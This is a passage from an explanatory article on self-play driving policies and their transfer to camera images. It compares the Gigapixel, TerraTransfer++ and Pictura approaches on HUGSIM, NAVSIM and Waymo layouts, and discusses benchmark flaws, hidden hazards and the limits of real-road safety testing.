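The Gigapixel student scored only slightly higher than plain imitation on both benchmarks, and imitation with extra recovery data roughly matched or exceeded it. For a simpler version that outputs only one path, the gain on HUGSIM was much larger, from 20.7 to 33.2. The student did worse in the extreme scenes, where other cars try to cause collisions. It tended to yield and get stuck, while DrivoR often outran those cars. In collisions, DrivoR averaged 5.3 m/s and the student 2.0 m/s.

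The simpler version scored 33.2 when the student drove every car in training, 30.1 when it drove only one, and 18.6 when it copied the teacher without practising its own recoveries. Most of the improvement therefore came from practising recovery. Some of the three-point gain from driving every car may come from additional data, because each car then supplies training examples. Adapting to real images without matching the internal features lowered the score to 18.5, so a poor adaptation can undo most of what the student learned in simulation.

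### A second student and a flawed comparison

TerraTransfer++ leaves out the simulated drawings. Its teacher learned by self-play over 2.4 billion km in TerraZero. The student adds small trainable layers to a general-purpose vision network. These layers learn from camera images to reproduce the relationships between scenes in the teacher's internal features, and the student also learns to match the teacher's action probabilities. Training the student took ten hours on eight GPUs and used 1.83 million nuPlan frames, or about 51 hours of driving.

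Across all 436 HUGSIM scenes, the teacher scored 0.562 with exact observations and the student scored 0.548 with cameras, only about 2.5% lower. The gap was larger in scenes from KITTI-360, one of the four source datasets, where the teacher scored 0.363 and the student 0.321.

These figures may make the switch look easier than it is. Xiong and colleagues also adapted the student with 300,000 images rendered from the test scenes, though these covered only 10% of the route length. A car on an unfamiliar street would not have such images. The student also receives the end point of the human's recorded drive as its goal, and exact information about its own motion.

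On an older set of 345 HUGSIM scenes, Xiong and colleagues report 0.518 for their student, compared with 0.466 for Xiaomi's DriveZero and 0.385 for Gigapixel. Besides the images from the test scenes, their student had a second advantage. Because it outputs only one action at a time, the researchers completed its plan with a gentle stop that automatically meets the comfort limits, while the other two systems had to supply their own plans. On NAVSIM-v2, a version of the TerraTransfer++ student that outputs its own plan scored 59.4, compared with 50.1 for Gigapixel's student.

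HUGSIM's extreme scenes are a poor measure of safety. Xiong and colleagues found that a program that only accelerates straight ahead scores 0.227 on them, higher than their student (0.162) or its teacher (0.158). In some of these scenes, other cars hit the tested car whatever it does, so waiting only reduces its progress. Gigapixel's low score in the extreme scenes is therefore weak evidence that it drives badly.

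### Hazards that only the teacher observes

A student can also learn the wrong behavior when its teacher observes things that it can't. Suppose one in 50 parked vans hides a cyclist who is about to ride out. The teacher observes the cyclist and slows down only at that van. All 50 vans look the same to the student, so if it matches the teacher's action probabilities as closely as it can, it slows down 2% of the time at every van. If it then always picks the most probable action, it never slows down.

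A policy trained on the images by reinforcement learning has a reason to slow down at every van. In the earlier junction example, slowing down lost about 0.01 and a crash lost 4. If driving on causes a crash at one van in 50, driving on loses 0.08 on average, about eight times as much as slowing down. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* acknowledges that a student may not be able to recover information its teacher had. *Pictura* makes this limitation its main argument for training without a teacher.

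### Self-play from camera views in Pictura

Pictura, developed mainly at the car-parts company Valeo, is fast enough to draw four camera views for every driver at every step of self-play. It draws road users as coloured boxes and includes parked cars and walls that block the view. Traffic lights are discs visible only from the direction of traffic they control.

The renderer runs on the same general-purpose processor cores as the neural network. On one H100 GPU, it produces up to 500,000 driver steps, or two million images, per second. When both ran on the same older processor, it was 1.4 to 4.1 times as fast as Gigapixel's fastest renderer. Rendering takes about 10% of each training round's time, so it is no longer the main bottleneck.

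The policy, called Alberti, was trained with PPO for 50 billion steps, or about 35 million km, on the CARLA maps. Each view measures 96 by 54 pixels. A small vision network learns to process the images while the rest of the policy learns to drive. Alberti still receives its own speed, goals and reward weights as numbers. It has no memory and receives only the current images, so it cannot measure how fast another car is moving.

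The researchers compared Alberti with two policies that had exact observations and trained for the same number of steps. One of these didn't receive other cars' speeds or its own position and angle in the lane. All the cars in each test used the same policy:

| | Exact observations | Exact, without speeds and lane position | Alberti |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CARLA maps: at-fault collision** | 4.3% | 3.7% | 6.0% |
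| **CARLA maps: left the road** | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| **CARLA maps: ran a red light** | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| **CARLA maps: km per infraction** | 33.5 | 27.0 | 11.6 |
| **Waymo layouts: at-fault collision** | 1.5% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| **Waymo layouts: left the road** | 6.7% | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| **Waymo layouts: goals reached** | 72% | 59% | 86% |

Alberti's main weakness on the CARLA maps was traffic lights. *Pictura* suggests that the lights may be too small in the images. At this resolution, a lamp 30 centimetres wide and 30 metres away would span less than one pixel if the simulator drew it at its real size. Policies with exact observations receive the light's state directly, even from far away.

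On layouts from Waymo recordings, Alberti did better than both other policies. The researchers attribute this to Pictura drawing CARLA and Waymo roads in the same style, while exact measurements such as lane spacing have different ranges in the two datasets. But GIGAFLOW's policy also used exact observations and trained on CARLA maps, and it left the road in fewer than 1% of Waymax scenes. Although the tests had different rules and traffic, GIGAFLOW's result suggests that the comparison policies did worse partly because of how they were trained. GIGAFLOW trained for 20 times as many steps and distorted its maps to make them more varied.

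Pictura also rendered the Waymo scenes, so Alberti never received a real camera image. The test shows that the policy can drive on new road layouts, but not that it can use a real camera. *Pictura* leaves adapting the policy to real images for later work.

The tests with blocked views are more informative. In 16 scenes, the researchers removed one nearby road user at a time, 88,000 times in all, and measured the change in each policy's value estimate and probability of braking. Removing completely hidden road users had no effect on Alberti, which was inevitable because its images didn't change. It did affect the policy with exact observations, which shows that this policy had learned to use information no camera could provide.

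The researchers then let both policies approach the same blind corners, with the other cars following recorded paths. Alberti approached more slowly than the exact policy when a car was hidden behind the corner, and stayed just as cautious when no car was there, whereas the exact policy sped up at the empty corners. This is the difference we would expect from the van example. Nobody has yet run the same test on a student such as Gigapixel's, so *Pictura*'s expectation that students inherit their teacher's behaviour at blind corners remains unconfirmed.

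### What the simulated views leave out

Neither Gigapixel nor Pictura simulates weather, realistic lighting or the detailed appearance of objects. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* also lists debris and unusual obstacles as things its boxes and lines cannot represent. A vision network trained on real images may recognise a fallen ladder, but the planning part of Gigapixel's student was never trained to drive around one.

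Simple boxes also leave out indicators, brake lights and gestures, which human drivers use to show their intentions. During adaptation, Gigapixel's student learns to draw the same conclusions from a real image as from a box without indicators, so this training does little to teach it to use a flashing indicator, even when the camera captures it clearly. A policy could pass the camera benchmarks and still miss the signals drivers use to settle who goes first at a real junction.

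### Physical cars and live human drivers

None of the camera results described here comes from a test in a moving car or in traffic with live human drivers. HUGSIM responds to the tested policy's actions, but its images and traffic are simulated. NAVSIM uses real camera images but scores a short plan, so it doesn't test how the policy handles the consequences of its actions over minutes of driving.

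Xiaomi reportedly uses a self-play policy in real vehicles, which suggests that the company considers self-play useful for a product. But deployment alone does not show how well the policy has learned human conventions, or how much self-play contributes compared with the rest of the driving system.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues want researchers to work on transfer to the physical world and to model sensors and perception much more closely, perhaps by combining self-play with realistic simulated camera images. They expect the closer modeling to need far more computation, but think more machines could keep training times manageable.

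Sisask and colleagues think their policies are not yet safe enough to drive a real car in Tartu. They consider it realistic to assume a perfect map because the car would stay in one city. Perfect detection of other road users is not realistic, so they plan to add blocked views and detection errors to training. They also propose training larger networks for longer.

It would take a long time to show on real roads that such a car is as safe as a human driver. A car that crashed at random at the American average rate of once per 829,000 km would have a 5% chance of driving 2.5 million km without a crash. At GIGAFLOW's average speed of about 20 km/h, a single car would need 14 years of continuous driving to cover that distance.

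Smaller experiments could test transfer to human drivers and transfer to real vehicles separately. People in a driving simulator could meet the policy at junctions while it still receives exact observations, so camera errors could not cause any failure to agree on who goes first. The policy could also drive a real car on a closed track among vehicles that follow fixed paths, which would test sensing, delay and tyre grip without negotiation with people.
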